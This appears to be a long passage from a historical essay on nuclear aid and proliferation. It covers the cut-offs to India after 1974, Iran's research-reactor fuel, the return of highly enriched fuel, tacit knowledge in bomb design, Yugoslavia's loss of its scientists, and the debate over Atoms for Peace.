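The United States did not intend to break with India in 1974, and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told American diplomats to keep their reaction low-key. Officials instead sought cooperation from other suppliers, and in 1975 seven exporting countries met in London to agree on common controls for nuclear exports. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which could make future aid harder to obtain everywhere, something no single supplier could do.

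In 1976 Senator Abraham Ribicoff raised the issue of American heavy water's role in India's nuclear explosion, and the resulting dispute delayed licences for exports to Tarapur. Congress then cut economic and military aid to countries that traded in enrichment or reprocessing technology without full safeguards. To keep receiving American reactors and fuel, the 1978 Act required countries without nuclear weapons to accept "full-scope" safeguards, meaning IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material and facilities. The safeguards at Tarapur covered only that plant, and India refused to extend them to the rest of its programme.

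India objected that the United States had promised in 1963 to supply Tarapur's fuel and could not add conditions afterwards. American officials also opposed India's plan to reprocess the station's used fuel. In June 1980, little more than two years after signing the law that required the cut-off, President Carter overrode it to send two shipments. He did so because Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan and he wanted better relations with India.

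President Reagan and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi settled the dispute in July 1982 by agreeing that France would supply the fuel until the 1963 agreement expired in 1993. According to Sarkar, the agreement India and France signed that November also provided for France to buy back the used fuel so that India could not reprocess it. India got its uranium without accepting full-scope safeguards, and the United States kept some protection against the use of the station's plutonium.

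The United States may also have gained a delay in Indian testing. India had been digging shafts for further tests since 1981. In May 1982 Lawrence Eagleburger, a senior State Department official, asked the visiting Indian foreign secretary what India was doing at Pokhran. Sarkar argues that the two sides reached an informal understanding that India would not test and the United States would resolve the fuel dispute, though she admits that this is hard to trace in the archives. Gandhi said that month that a test was not likely, and India did not test again until 1998. The long gap had other causes as well, but fuel at least gave American diplomats something to offer, while Canada had nothing comparable after it left Rajasthan.

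French reactor fuel is the clearest example of what a country could lose when a supplier cut it off. India was building a test reactor to a French design at Kalpakkam, on its south-east coast. It was a fast reactor, a type that does not slow its neutrons and can make more fissile material than it uses. Thirty Indian engineers had gone to the French centre at Cadarache to complete the design, and India took charge of the construction. Eleven days before the Pokhran explosion, France and India agreed on safeguards for the highly enriched uranium that France was to supply. After the explosion, the French government demanded stricter terms, India refused, and France did not supply the fuel.

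India did not want to build an enrichment plant for one reactor, so it developed a plutonium-rich carbide fuel that nobody had tested in a reactor. The reactor started in October 1985 with only 22 fuel assemblies, though the original design had 65. It ran at no more than 1 megawatt until 1992 and had reached 17.4 megawatts by 2002, compared with the 40 it was designed for. The official Indian history presents the new fuel as an opportunity as well as a setback, and the fuel did perform well. But the embargo left India with a much weaker reactor for many years. India still had the design, which its engineers had brought home from Cadarache.

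### How India finished the Rajasthan reactors

Canada agreed in 1963 to sell India a 200-megawatt CANDU power reactor, which uses natural uranium and heavy water. A Canadian export-credit agency financed $35 million of the $79 million cost, and the deal included blueprints. A 1966 contract added a second reactor, with $38.5 million in Canadian financing. Canada completed the first reactor in 1973, and the second was still under construction when India carried out its nuclear test.

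Indian staff had already learned how to build a reactor by working on the first one at Rajasthan, which Canada constructed with Indian personnel on the team, according to the official Indian history. When the Canadians stopped work, India had the blueprints, a finished reactor on the same site and people who had helped build it. In China, many nuclear projects had no comparable model to follow when Soviet specialists left in 1960. India's advantages probably did much to keep it able to build the second Rajasthan reactor.

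India still lacked heavy water, which its own plants were slow to produce. On 11 June 1976, less than a month after Canada's final withdrawal, it signed a contract to buy 200 tons from the Soviet Union. The Soviet government insisted on IAEA safeguards and a written promise not to use the resulting material in any nuclear explosive. The first deliveries arrived in December. The sale undercut Canada's embargo, although the Soviet government had accepted much of Canada's argument about peaceful explosions.

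India completed the second reactor in 1981, fifteen years after its contract. The first had taken ten years, and builders normally expect a second copy to go faster. Five years is therefore a reasonable rough estimate of the delay, with Canada's withdrawal as its main cause. India's ordinary construction problems, which also slowed later reactors, may have contributed. Noble attributes long delays and extra costs at reactors and heavy-water plants to the loss of Canadian help, but does not estimate how much money was involved.

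The second reactor later broke down badly. Nuclear Engineering International's *RAPS 2 on road to full recovery* describes it as "almost given up for dead" before engineers replaced more than 250 of its 306 coolant channels, the tubes that hold the fuel. The magazine does not blame the Canadian cut-off, which may not have been the cause, since Canada also had to replace the tubes in some of its own early reactors at Pickering, Ontario. But India had lost easy access to the people solving the same problem there.

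Even that separation was incomplete. In 1988 Canada let India and Pakistan into the CANDU Owners Group, where operators share technical and safety information. Canada wanted to prevent a badly maintained reactor from melting down, which would endanger people nearby and hurt its own future sales. After India's 1998 weapon tests, there were reports that Indian scientists had kept access to Canadian expertise through personal contacts. Noble notes that export controls are much harder to enforce on individual scientists than on equipment.

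India went on to base its own power programme on the Canadian design. It began operating two reactors near Madras between 1984 and 1986 and two more at Narora in 1991 and 1992. By 2006 it had 13 completed reactors based on CANDU technology and five under construction. Most had a capacity of 220 megawatts or less, close to the original Canadian model, and two newer ones had 540. Because Indian engineers could build the reactors themselves, they did not need Canada's permission when they later extended the design to 700 megawatts.

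### How self-reliant India was

The National Security Archive says that foreign technical assistance sustained the civilian side of India's early nuclear programme until 1974. Cole Harvey, an American non-proliferation researcher, gave nearly the opposite account in *The U.S.-India Reprocessing Agreement and Its Implications*, writing that before 2008 India's nuclear industry had "developed domestically with little outside aid". Harvey was mainly explaining the 2010 agreement that let India reprocess American-origin fuel, and his description fits the later Indian reactors much better than the first ones.

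Indian officials have long blamed Western sanctions for the delays and overruns of their power programme. Tellis (2024), in *Reclaiming the Promise of Nuclear Power in India*, thinks there is much truth in this. But he objects to the claim that the programme was self-reliant, because sanctions could do such damage only to a programme that depended on foreign help. He traces that help from Apsara, India's first reactor, through CIRUS to the heavy-water power reactors, and includes the Trombay plant that reprocessed fuel and eventually supplied plutonium for weapons.

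Both sides can find support in the Apsara reactor. India's official history says Indian scientists designed and built the whole system themselves in about a year, and that it was the first reactor in Asia outside the Soviet Union. But Britain supplied the enriched fuel, and Apsara could not have run in 1956 without it.

Tellis credits India's engineers with work after 1974 that included redesigning major parts of the reactors and building centrifuges, heavy-water plants and several types of fuel. On this evidence, India was dependent when it began and became largely independent in heavy-water reactors, partly because the cut-off forced it to. It still bought large reactors cooled by ordinary water from Russia.

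India's isolation lasted 34 years, until the Nuclear Suppliers Group allowed trade with it again in 2008. It seems to have held back India's electricity generation more than its plutonium production. Bhabha had predicted 8,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 1980, but in 2024 India had only 7,425, which supplied about 3 per cent of its electricity. Harvey reports that around 2010 the country's power reactors needed about 430 tons of uranium a year to run at 80 per cent of capacity, while its mines produced about 300 tons, some of which went to the weapons programme. The uranium embargo therefore hurt the civilian reactors most, since the government could give the military priority for the uranium it mined.

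The embargo does not account for the whole shortfall. Tellis also lists high capital costs, expensive land, local opposition, design faults found during construction, and the practice of building reactors one or two at a time, which kept suppliers from gaining economies of scale. Bhabha's forecast was also far too optimistic, so the shortfall against it is a poor measure of what Canada and the United States achieved.

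After the test, India itself became a possible supplier. The head of its atomic energy department, Homi Sethna, told American officials that Egypt and Libya had approached him for the technology to make weapons, and said India would not provide it. He later reported refusing requests from Brazil, Argentina and Egypt for reprocessing technology, but warned that he did not know how long this policy would last. Canada and the United States could stop helping India, but they then had to rely on its restraint to keep it from sharing what it knew.

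### Iran and the fuel for the Tehran reactor

Iran was one of the countries that sought India's help. In the 1970s the shah planned to import 20 power reactors with a total capacity of 23 million kilowatts. Iran signed contracts with French and West German suppliers and an initial contract for eight American reactors in 1978. From India it wanted the know-how to develop its own programme. Sarkar could not establish how much India provided before the 1979 revolution disrupted the arrangement.

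The United States supplied the Tehran Research Reactor under Atoms for Peace. The 5-megawatt reactor began operating in 1967 on highly enriched American fuel. After the revolution Washington stopped supplying fuel, but the reactor stayed in Tehran with the Iranians who had learned to run it. Iran turned to Argentina, which redesigned the core to use uranium enriched to just under 20 per cent and delivered about 116 kilograms of it in 1993.

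By 2009 that fuel was running low, and Iran asked the IAEA to help it find more. The United States, Russia and France proposed that Iran send out 1,200 kilograms of its low-enriched uranium, most of its stock at the time. Russia would enrich it further and France would make it into fuel for the reactor. The deal would have met a medical need and taken away material that Iran might turn into a bomb. It failed partly because the parties could not agree on whether the uranium would leave before the fuel arrived. In February 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to 20 per cent, saying it needed the fuel for the reactor. Two years later it loaded the reactor with fuel it had made itself.

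It is still disputed whether Iran enriched uranium to 20 per cent to fuel the reactor or used the reactor as a pretext. Iran did need fuel, and its suppliers had twice left it without a secure source. But enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes most of the work required to reach weapons grade, and Iran went on to produce far more of it than one small reactor could soon use. The American cut-off gave Iran a civilian argument for learning the skill that the United States most wanted to keep from it. Continued deliveries would have weakened that argument, though they might not have changed Iran's plans.

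Diplomacy removed uranium from Iran but not Iran's ability to replace it. In December 2015, under that year's nuclear agreement, Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched material to Russia. The United States left the agreement in 2018. Iran resumed enrichment to 20 per cent in January 2021 and reached 60 per cent that April. The IAEA estimated that by mid-June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

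Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and American aircraft struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan nine days later. Israel also killed more than ten nuclear scientists in an attempt to destroy skills directly. An American defence spokesman said in July that the attacks had set the programme back by up to two years. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, acknowledged severe damage but said the country would not give up enrichment, which he called an achievement of its own scientists. The American and Iranian governments both had reasons to present the outcome as they did, but neither claimed that Iran had lost the knowledge of how to enrich uranium.

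Grossi, the IAEA's head, took the same view of Iran's nuclear knowledge in an interview with CBS News after the bombing resumed in 2026. The strikes did the most damage to equipment. They also left it uncertain what had happened to the uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and removed some experts from a workforce that had been enriching uranium for nearly two decades.

### Fuel that went back

Suppliers have recovered fuel more often than any other part of their nuclear aid. In the spring of 1975, as North Vietnamese forces advanced, American specialists removed the fuel from the research reactor at Dalat, in South Vietnam, and flew it out of the country days before the town fell. They did not have to fight for access because the South Vietnamese government, an American ally, still held the site.

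Removing the fuel shut the reactor down but did not end Vietnam's nuclear work. The Soviet Union rebuilt the reactor at twice its former power and supplied fuel for its restart in 1983. Some of the new fuel was highly enriched uranium, which this time the supplier got back by agreement. Vietnam sent about 4 kilograms of it to Russia in 2007 and the last 11 or so in 2013, after converting the reactor to lower-enriched fuel, and kept the reactor and its staff working.

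The Dalat returns belonged to a programme that the United States, Russia and the IAEA began in 2002 to bring home highly enriched fuel of Soviet and Russian origin. It has recovered more than two tonnes of highly enriched uranium from over a dozen countries. The United States had opened its own programme in 1996, with plans to accept up to about 20 tonnes of American-origin fuel, not all of it highly enriched, from 41 countries. Recipients had to agree in every case, and many wanted to because the used fuel was dangerous and expensive to store and their reactors could run on fuel less useful for weapons.

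Countries sometimes agreed to give up nuclear material in return for financial help. In August 2002, Yugoslavia gave up about 48 kilograms of unused, highly enriched uranium at the Vinča institute, near Belgrade. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private American foundation, promised $5 million to help deal with the used fuel that remained there, because the American government could not pay for that work.

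Iraq was an exception, but recovering the material there took force. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to surrender its weapons-usable nuclear material. The IAEA then had Iraq's French- and Soviet-supplied highly enriched fuel shipped to Russia, finishing in February 1994. Iraq cooperated under a ceasefire that its enemies had dictated, with inspectors already in the country.

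Suppliers still write a right of return into their agreements. The US–India agreement of 2007 allows the United States to reclaim the fuel and components it has supplied, along with the plutonium India makes from them. But Harvey points out that a new Indian test would not automatically suspend cooperation. A long suspension of the reprocessing arrangement would oblige the two countries to discuss compensation for lost electricity. The right of return therefore gives a supplier a bargaining position but doesn't guarantee that it will get its uranium back.

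| Part of aid | Example | Recovered? | By what means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | American fuel at Dalat, 1975 | Yes | American team removed it while an ally held the site |
| Materials | Highly enriched fuel of Soviet and Russian origin, from 2002 | Yes, more than two tonnes | Recipients' consent, sometimes with payment |
| Materials | Plutonium from CIRUS | No | None; India used some in its 1974 test |
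| Equipment | CIRUS reactor | No | None; India closed it in 2010 under a later deal |
| Documents | Blueprints for the Rajasthan reactors | No | None; India built more reactors on the design |
| Skills | Indian engineers on the Rajasthan team; Iranian enrichment staff | No | None; bombing and killings did not remove Iran's know-how |
| Continuing services | American fuel deliveries to Tarapur and Tehran | Nothing to recover | Supplier could stop; France, Argentina and then Iran itself filled the gap |

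## How long the know-how lasted and how often it led to weapons

Canada could not take back what Indian engineers had learned at Rajasthan, and air strikes did not remove Iran's skill at enrichment. The record supports calling such transfers irreversible in the sense that the supplier cannot undo them. The claim that the recipient keeps the know-how for good is much stronger, because the people who hold it retire, emigrate and die. A recipient may also keep the know-how for decades and never build a weapon.

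### Whether a country can forget how to build a bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that nuclear weapons could be uninvented in an important though qualified sense. They were replying to a claim often made by people who think nuclear disarmament is impossible, that nobody can uninvent the bomb. Designing a weapon takes tacit knowledge, and if designers stop working and train no successors, that knowledge is lost when they die. A government that later wanted a bomb would have to go through something like the original invention again.

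The two men, who worked at the University of Edinburgh, did not claim that the physics would vanish. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of explicit knowledge as information that people can put into words or symbols. This kind of knowledge, such as textbooks and technical drawings, would survive. Their argument depends on how much of the work requires knowledge that can't be recorded this way.

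The article, which MacKenzie reprinted in his essay collection *Knowing Machines* (1996), begins with the American bomb project, where physicists badly underestimated the work. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, thought three experienced theorists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The laboratory's first staffing plan called for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. The physicists had expected producing fissile material to be hard and the rest to be easy, but much of the extra work was engineering that nuclear physics did not cover.

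In interviews for the same study, designers at Los Alamos and at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, insisted that they still needed judgement to know which calculations to trust, even though by the 1980s they had computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines and the results of many test explosions. One had tried to write a secret textbook of weapons design but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". The designers estimated that a newcomer with the right physics background needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully competent. One estimated that the country had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976, while another counted about seventy.

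These designers had a reason to stress their own judgement. Many opposed a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the claim that only testing could train a designer supported their position. MacKenzie and Spinardi raise this objection themselves, and answer that laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and that the computer specialists, who had the most reason to defend the programs, also thought them inadequate. But nearly all their interviewees had worked on sophisticated weapons, and judgement may matter much less for a simple, bulky one.

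### What it took to repeat earlier work

The dates that MacKenzie and Spinardi collected do not show that countries with documents built their first bombs much faster than the Americans did. If documents were enough, those countries should have been much faster.

| Country | Work began | First test | Years | Close contact with an earlier design team | Set out to copy an earlier bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
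| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No evidence of it |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No |

The Soviet Union had the best documents. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs gave it a diagram and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, chose to copy that bomb because it seemed safer than his team's own design. He asked for 70 people and had to explain why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. He later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work.

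Britain had documents and more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. The scientists wrote a manual from memory, hoping to copy the American bomb without repeating the labour. In 1944 British planners expected to need fewer than 400 staff for all their atomic research, including reactors. By early 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons alone. Even with their Los Alamos experience, the British could not make an exact copy, and they changed the design before their first test.

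Pakistan is a weaker case because the evidence comes from American officials rather than from the programme. They said that China had given Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb China had already tested, and that Pakistani engineers still needed several years to master the design.

Iraq's nuclear weapons programme started in the mid-1970s with plenty of money, a thorough search of the published literature and many foreign purchases, including computer programs. By the Gulf War of 1991 it had neither the fissile material for a bomb nor a finished design. The inspectors who dismantled the programme afterwards found that its main weakness was a shortage of skilled people. Israel had also bombed the reactor from which Iraq probably hoped to get plutonium, so lack of skill does not explain the whole delay.

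The dates in the table are weak evidence about design, because each country also needed years to produce fissile material and the totals do not separate the two. China, for example, rehearsed its bomb before Lanzhou had delivered the uranium for it, so its nine years probably reflect enrichment more than design. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that the durations cannot settle the question, since governments also differed in urgency and resources.

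The Livermore case avoids this difficulty because the laboratory could draw on the American stock of fissile material. Its staff also had access to the documents at Los Alamos, although relations between the two laboratories were poor. The first two bombs Livermore tested, in 1953, failed so badly that one left its tower standing, and the laboratory had no success until 1955. But Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos, and trying something new would have been risky for anyone. The first tests by other countries all seem to have worked, which counts against a strong version of the argument, in which outsiders could hardly build a working bomb without personal instruction.

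The evidence suggests that documents save a new programme from many false starts, but that a large organisation still has to acquire the skills for itself, usually over several years. Fissile material, which Robichaud considers the limiting factor, may well be the largest obstacle, but the physicists of 1942 were wrong to think that little work would remain once they had it.

### How quickly skill might fade

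Most of this evidence shows how hard weapons skill is to acquire. It is reasonable to infer that the skill would also disappear without practice, since whatever people learn only by doing must be hard to preserve in a file. How fast it would disappear is unknown. The training figures suggest that a country that trained no new designers for a whole career, perhaps thirty or forty years, would have almost no experienced designers left, while after a ten-year gap many would still be at work.

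Gusterson (2005) describes how the American laboratories, after nuclear testing ended, were training a new generation to look after weapons it could not test. Even the choice of a new glue for an ageing weapon could alarm the design teams. Staff were also trying to interpret test data from the 1950s and 1960s that had sat in filing cabinets for decades. The data were still useful, but staff had to relearn how to use them. The United States was thus working hard, and spending a great deal of money, to keep knowledge it already had.

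Newer technology, however, makes lost know-how easier to rebuild. During the war, rooms full of people with mechanical calculators did arithmetic that any cheap computer can now do, and some programs derived from those of the weapons laboratories can be bought. A country that lost its designers would not have to start again from 1942 conditions. MacKenzie and Spinardi also think tacit knowledge may have mattered less in moving from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb, because three of the four countries that followed the United States made that step faster than the United States did.

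They stated the limits of their claim most plainly in a newspaper article for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* They wrote that nothing in their research ruled out that people prepared to take short cuts could build a crude device fairly quickly. Uninvention in their sense would make a reliable weapon slower to redevelop, but not impossible.

### How Yugoslavia lost its scientists

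The argument so far applies to weapons designers, whom civilian aid programmes did not train. Countries can also lose civilian nuclear skills, and foreign aid can speed the loss. Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, traced this process in Yugoslavia, a communist country independent of Moscow that took nuclear aid from both sides in the Cold War.

In 1956 the Soviet Union agreed to build Yugoslavia a 6.5-megawatt heavy-water reactor at Vinča, near Belgrade, and it also helped with a smaller one for training. The United States offered a third reactor in 1960, for an institute in Ljubljana, and $150,000 worth of equipment for a laboratory to extract plutonium from used fuel. Norwegian engineers began teaching reprocessing in 1962. In 1966 the staff at Vinča separated their first small quantities of plutonium.

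Hymans criticises most writers on proliferation for assuming that a recipient gets whatever a supplier gives. He thinks they overlook the scientists' careers. To describe the scientists' choices, he borrows a scheme from the economist Albert Hirschman, in which someone unhappy with an organisation can accept it as it is (loyalty), complain (voice) or leave (exit). Foreign cooperation makes loyalty less attractive and the other two easier. A physicist with an international reputation has much to lose by disappearing into a secret weapons project, where he cannot publish. He can complain more safely, because friends abroad will notice if the government punishes him, and he can leave more easily, because foreign laboratories already know how good he is.

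Many Yugoslavs did leave. Dragoljub Jovanović, a physicist who had fallen out with the head of Vinča, advised his best students to leave the country while they were young. In the mid-1950s several of them, including his son, went to North America on scholarships connected with nuclear cooperation and stayed. Senior people followed. Seven men had led one of the three main nuclear institutes during the programme's first decade. By 1961 six of them had resigned and four had left the country, and the seventh went in 1964.

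One of the six was Anton Peterlin, the founding director of the institute in Ljubljana. After losing a political struggle, he held professorships in Germany and then ran a laboratory in the United States. The administrator who replaced him tried to keep a promising physicist, Bogdan Povh, at home by refusing to let him even attend conferences. Povh, who had never thought of emigrating before, crossed into Germany on a tourist visa in 1962 and later directed a Max Planck institute.

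Ivan Supek, who ran the institute in Zagreb, stayed and complained. He steered the institute towards theoretical physics to keep it out of weapons work. When the government ordered it to design a reactor that would also make plutonium, the work did not get far. Supek counted on his fame abroad to protect him, and it largely did. He lost his directorship in 1958 but kept his seat on the national commission's scientific council, where he opposed the government's nuclear plans until 1962.

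Some of those who came home did not help pursue weapons either. Dragoslav Popović's training in Norway seems clearly dangerous, since he measured a property of uranium-235 there that the nuclear powers had kept secret. But in 1961 he became the IAEA's director of safeguards, and in that post he helped make Yugoslavia one of the first countries to sign a safeguards agreement.

The programme collapsed after 1966, when the government halved its budget. Two years later, French visitors found that 20 per cent of Vinča's scientific staff were working abroad. Between 1968 and 1973 the country lost 1,384 scientists of all kinds. Western European companies also recruited its metallurgists, and by 1970 about a third of the most highly qualified worked outside Yugoslavia.

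Tito, Yugoslavia's leader, ordered a bomb in 1974, a few weeks after India's test. Ivo Slaus, a physicist who attended the meeting, thought the order was either megalomania or a bluff. Less than a month later, Slaus left for a research post in Washington that he had arranged long before. The project made essentially no progress before Tito died in 1980, and it had petered out by 1987. The plutonium work of 1966 had not left the country with a team that could start a serious weapons effort eight years later.

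### How much of the collapse came from foreign aid

Hymans blames Yugoslavia's failure to build a bomb mostly on bad management and political infighting, and argues that foreign ties made the damage worse and harder to repair. The programme would have lost many people anyway because of the budget cut and the opening of the borders to emigration around 1965. Some of those who left also owed little to the aid of the 1950s. Peterlin had earned his doctorate in Berlin in 1938, and the Dutch physicist Robert Walen, who left his post at Vinča in 1954, had come to Yugoslavia from Paris.

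The scholarship students are better evidence, because Yugoslavia strictly controlled emigration in the mid-1950s and they probably could not have left without an official reason to travel. Most of the 440 scientists who trained abroad during the decade returned, though Hymans thinks many did so because they could not get a job in the West. But the programme had so few first-rate physicists that it could not spare even the small number who stayed abroad.

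Hymans's theory predicts the greatest losses in badly managed programmes, and Yugoslavia's was very badly managed. That makes it an easy test in one respect, although Hymans presents it as a hard one because the country had a growing economy and received exceptional amounts of aid. A well-run programme in a country of similar size would be a better test.

Hymans's main exception is India, which had enough scientists to lose some to emigration and a competent civil service to organise the rest. The same reasoning covers China, which was also large enough to bear the loss. Hymans suggests in passing that Soviet cooperation may have caused less emigration than Western cooperation. The Chinese case fits, because the physicists who worked at Dubna went home to a weapons programme that badly needed them, and few could have hoped for a career in Moscow.

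Emigrants can also come back. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s, spied on his employers and returned to become the best-known figure in Pakistan's bomb programme. Hymans rightly argues that ordinary security at the Dutch company would have ended Khan's spying almost as soon as it began. But the benefit of the brain drain then depends on the host's security, and Khan alone did more for proliferation than a large number of scientists who stayed abroad could do against it.

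### Whether aid raised the odds of weapons

Case studies cannot show what aid usually did, because historians choose countries that interest them. India attracts attention because it built a bomb, and Hymans picked Yugoslavia partly to correct for that bias. Political scientists have compared many countries at once and reached conflicting answers, which Hymans summarises.

Matthew Kroenig argues that only what he calls sensitive nuclear assistance, such as the export of reprocessing technology, makes proliferation more likely. In a 2009 article on civilian cooperation agreements, Matthew Fuhrmann concludes that even routine civilian aid has done so on average. Philipp Bleek used hazard models, which estimate the chance that a country takes a certain step in a given year if it has not already done so. His results support neither claim, and in some versions countries with civilian aid were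 significantly less likely to acquire weapons. Bleek did not believe aid could have this effect and suspected he had left out some third factor. Alexander Montgomery found something similar and was readier to believe it, because many recipients are too poorly organised to absorb the aid.

The main difficulty for all of these studies is that countries do not receive aid at random. A government that wants a bomb has a strong reason to ask for reactors and training, so aid and weapons may be correlated even if the aid contributes nothing to building them.

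In an invented example, 10 of 100 countries want a bomb, and 5 of those 10 will start a weapons programme whether or not they receive aid. Countries that want a bomb seek aid more eagerly, so 8 of the 10 get it, compared with 32 of the other 90. If half of the aided countries that want a bomb go ahead, and half of the unaided ones, then 4 of the 40 aided countries start a programme (10 per cent), compared with 1 of the 60 unaided countries (under 2 per cent). Someone who compared only these rates would conclude that aid made a weapons programme six times as likely, even though it had no effect.

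Suppliers' choices can also make aid seem to protect against weapons when it doesn't. Suppose suppliers distrust the 10 ambitious countries and help only 2 of them, along with 38 of the other 90. Now 1 of the 40 aided countries starts a programme, compared with 4 of the 60 unaided ones. This kind of selection could explain Bleek's result, but so could the brain drain that Hymans describes.

Both patterns occurred. Chinese leaders asked Soviet officials about a bomb in 1952, before they had any nuclear aid. In 1978 the United States began refusing reactors and fuel to countries without full safeguards, which excluded some of the countries it suspected most of seeking weapons.

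Researchers can reduce the problem by allowing for measurable factors such as a country's wealth, rivals and alliances, and by checking whether the aid came before the first signs of interest in weapons. But a government may secretly want weapons for years before any sign appears. Aid that a supplier gave for its own reasons provides a better test because it depended less on the recipient's plans. Yugoslavia, for example, got much of its aid because both blocs were courting it. However, a country caught between two armed blocs may also have more reason to want a bomb.

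Kroenig looks only at sensitive assistance, such as reprocessing technology. Reprocessing leads directly to fissile material, so it is easy to see how this assistance could contribute to a bomb. But a country without power reactors that asks for reprocessing is more likely to want weapons than one that asks for a course in isotopes. The selection problem is therefore probably worse for sensitive assistance than for Fuhrmann's routine agreements, which makes a strong association with weapons harder to interpret.

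Kroenig and Montgomery also draw opposite lessons from tacit knowledge. Montgomery argues that suppliers often do not or cannot pass on the skill that makes technology work, so they transfer less than it seems. Kroenig agrees that this skill matters but sees it as another reason to fear sensitive assistance, presumably because a supplier that sends experts provides skill that a buyer of drawings cannot get. The example of the Soviet lecturers in China, who taught a great deal but also withheld a great deal, supports both arguments.

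Results also depend on whether a study counts attempts or finished weapons. All four data sets that Hymans checked list Yugoslavia as having at least fifteen years of weapons activity between the early 1950s and the late 1980s. Yugoslavia received heavy aid, so it makes aid look dangerous in a study that counts attempts, but not in one that counts finished weapons, because it never came close to building one. Only ten countries are known to have built a bomb and kept or dismantled it, so the treatment of a few doubtful cases could change a result.

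Averages may also combine opposite effects. If aid helped India's programme and harmed Yugoslavia's, the average depends on how many countries of each type received aid, and it would be a poor guide to how aid would affect the next recipient. A supplier would learn more from asking whether that country has enough scientists, can manage them, and gives them reasons to stay.

By mid-1959 the United States had nuclear agreements with 41 countries. The Soviet Union, China and North Korea were not among them, so at most six of the 41 have ever had a bomb of their own. One of those six is Britain, which had tested a bomb before any agreement existed. Civilian aid was therefore seldom enough by itself to lead to weapons. It may still have made them more likely, because even a large increase in a small risk would leave most recipients without weapons.

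### The quarrel over Atoms for Peace

Unlike the statisticians, writers on the history of Atoms for Peace ask what the programme as a whole did to the world. Leonard Weiss asked in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2003 whether it had sped up proliferation by helping some countries get more advanced arsenals than they would otherwise have had, and concluded that "the answer is yes". His claim is about speed and quality, so it could be true even if the same countries would eventually have built weapons without any help.

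Peter Lavoy, a former American security official, replied that year in an article for the Arms Control Association that Weiss's verdict was correct but incomplete. He agreed that Israel, India and Pakistan had diverted American assistance to military uses, but added that the programme had created demand for nuclear technology as well as meeting it. Argentina, Brazil and Pakistan had no nuclear programme beforehand, and the cheap technology helped local enthusiasts persuade their governments. In late 1955 nearly two million Indians visited an American exhibition in New Delhi with working models and a reactor diagram 30 feet high.

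Lavoy weighed this against the IAEA, the idea of safeguards and the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons, all of which he traced to Eisenhower's initiative. He saw the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a refined version of that initiative. He argued that these instruments had detected and stopped the diversion of civilian technology in Argentina, Brazil, Taiwan and South Korea. He also pointed out that far fewer countries had nuclear weapons than forecasters in the 1950s and 1960s had expected.

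His list of successes should be discounted somewhat. He says Argentina and Brazil owed their nuclear programmes to Atoms for Peace, but he also counts them as countries that its inspections restrained. Preventing a danger Atoms for Peace helped create is a smaller achievement than preventing one that already existed. Taiwan and South Korea depended on the United States for their defence, so American pressure may have mattered more there than inspections did.

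Weiss and Lavoy disagree most deeply over whether governments would have accepted inspections without getting anything in return, which neither could observe. If Eisenhower could have had his agency and its safeguards without distributing reactors, spreading the technology only hurt non-proliferation. But India led the opposition to safeguards in 1959 even while it was receiving aid, and the Soviet Union was offering reactors with no conditions. It is hard to see why poorer countries would have admitted inspectors for nothing. Getting governments to accept inspections probably did require some aid, though much less might have been enough.

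### Persistence, capability and intent

Know-how lasted where a state kept paying people to use it. India kept building reactors to the Canadian design and Iranians kept enriching uranium, but Yugoslavia's scientists dispersed within a few years of the budget cut. A country with nuclear power stations will go on training reactor engineers, but it has no civilian work for weapons designers, so weapons skills should fade sooner once the government stops paying for them.

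This suggests treating irreversibility as a matter of degree, as Ritchie (2023) does in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*. He argues that a government can make disarmament harder to reverse by undoing the whole system behind its weapons, including the materials, the institutions, the skills and the value people attach to the weapons. An outside supplier of nuclear aid can withhold materials and parts, but it has little say over whether the recipient keeps its institutions running.

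The capability that aid produced was real but easy to overestimate. In 1964 an official American estimate listed Yugoslavia among only eleven countries that could make nuclear weapons, or soon would be able to, if they decided to try. Ten years later its government decided to try but could not make them. The estimate was probably reasonable for its date, given the reactors and the reprocessing work. Counting reactors may miss a decline in capability, because equipment stays in place when the people who understand it leave. It may also underestimate a country that has little equipment but a large, well-trained workforce that could build more.

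Intent has been the least predictable of the three. Denis Healey, a future British defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted making the bomb once it had the physical ability. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might obtain nuclear weapons by the 1970s. After India's test, the CIA thought ten more countries had the potential and the incentive to build them. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have done so since, and South Africa dismantled its six warheads in 1989. Robichaud, who collected these forecasts for Asterisk, counts nine nuclear-armed countries today and about two dozen that keep some ability to build a bomb as a hedge.

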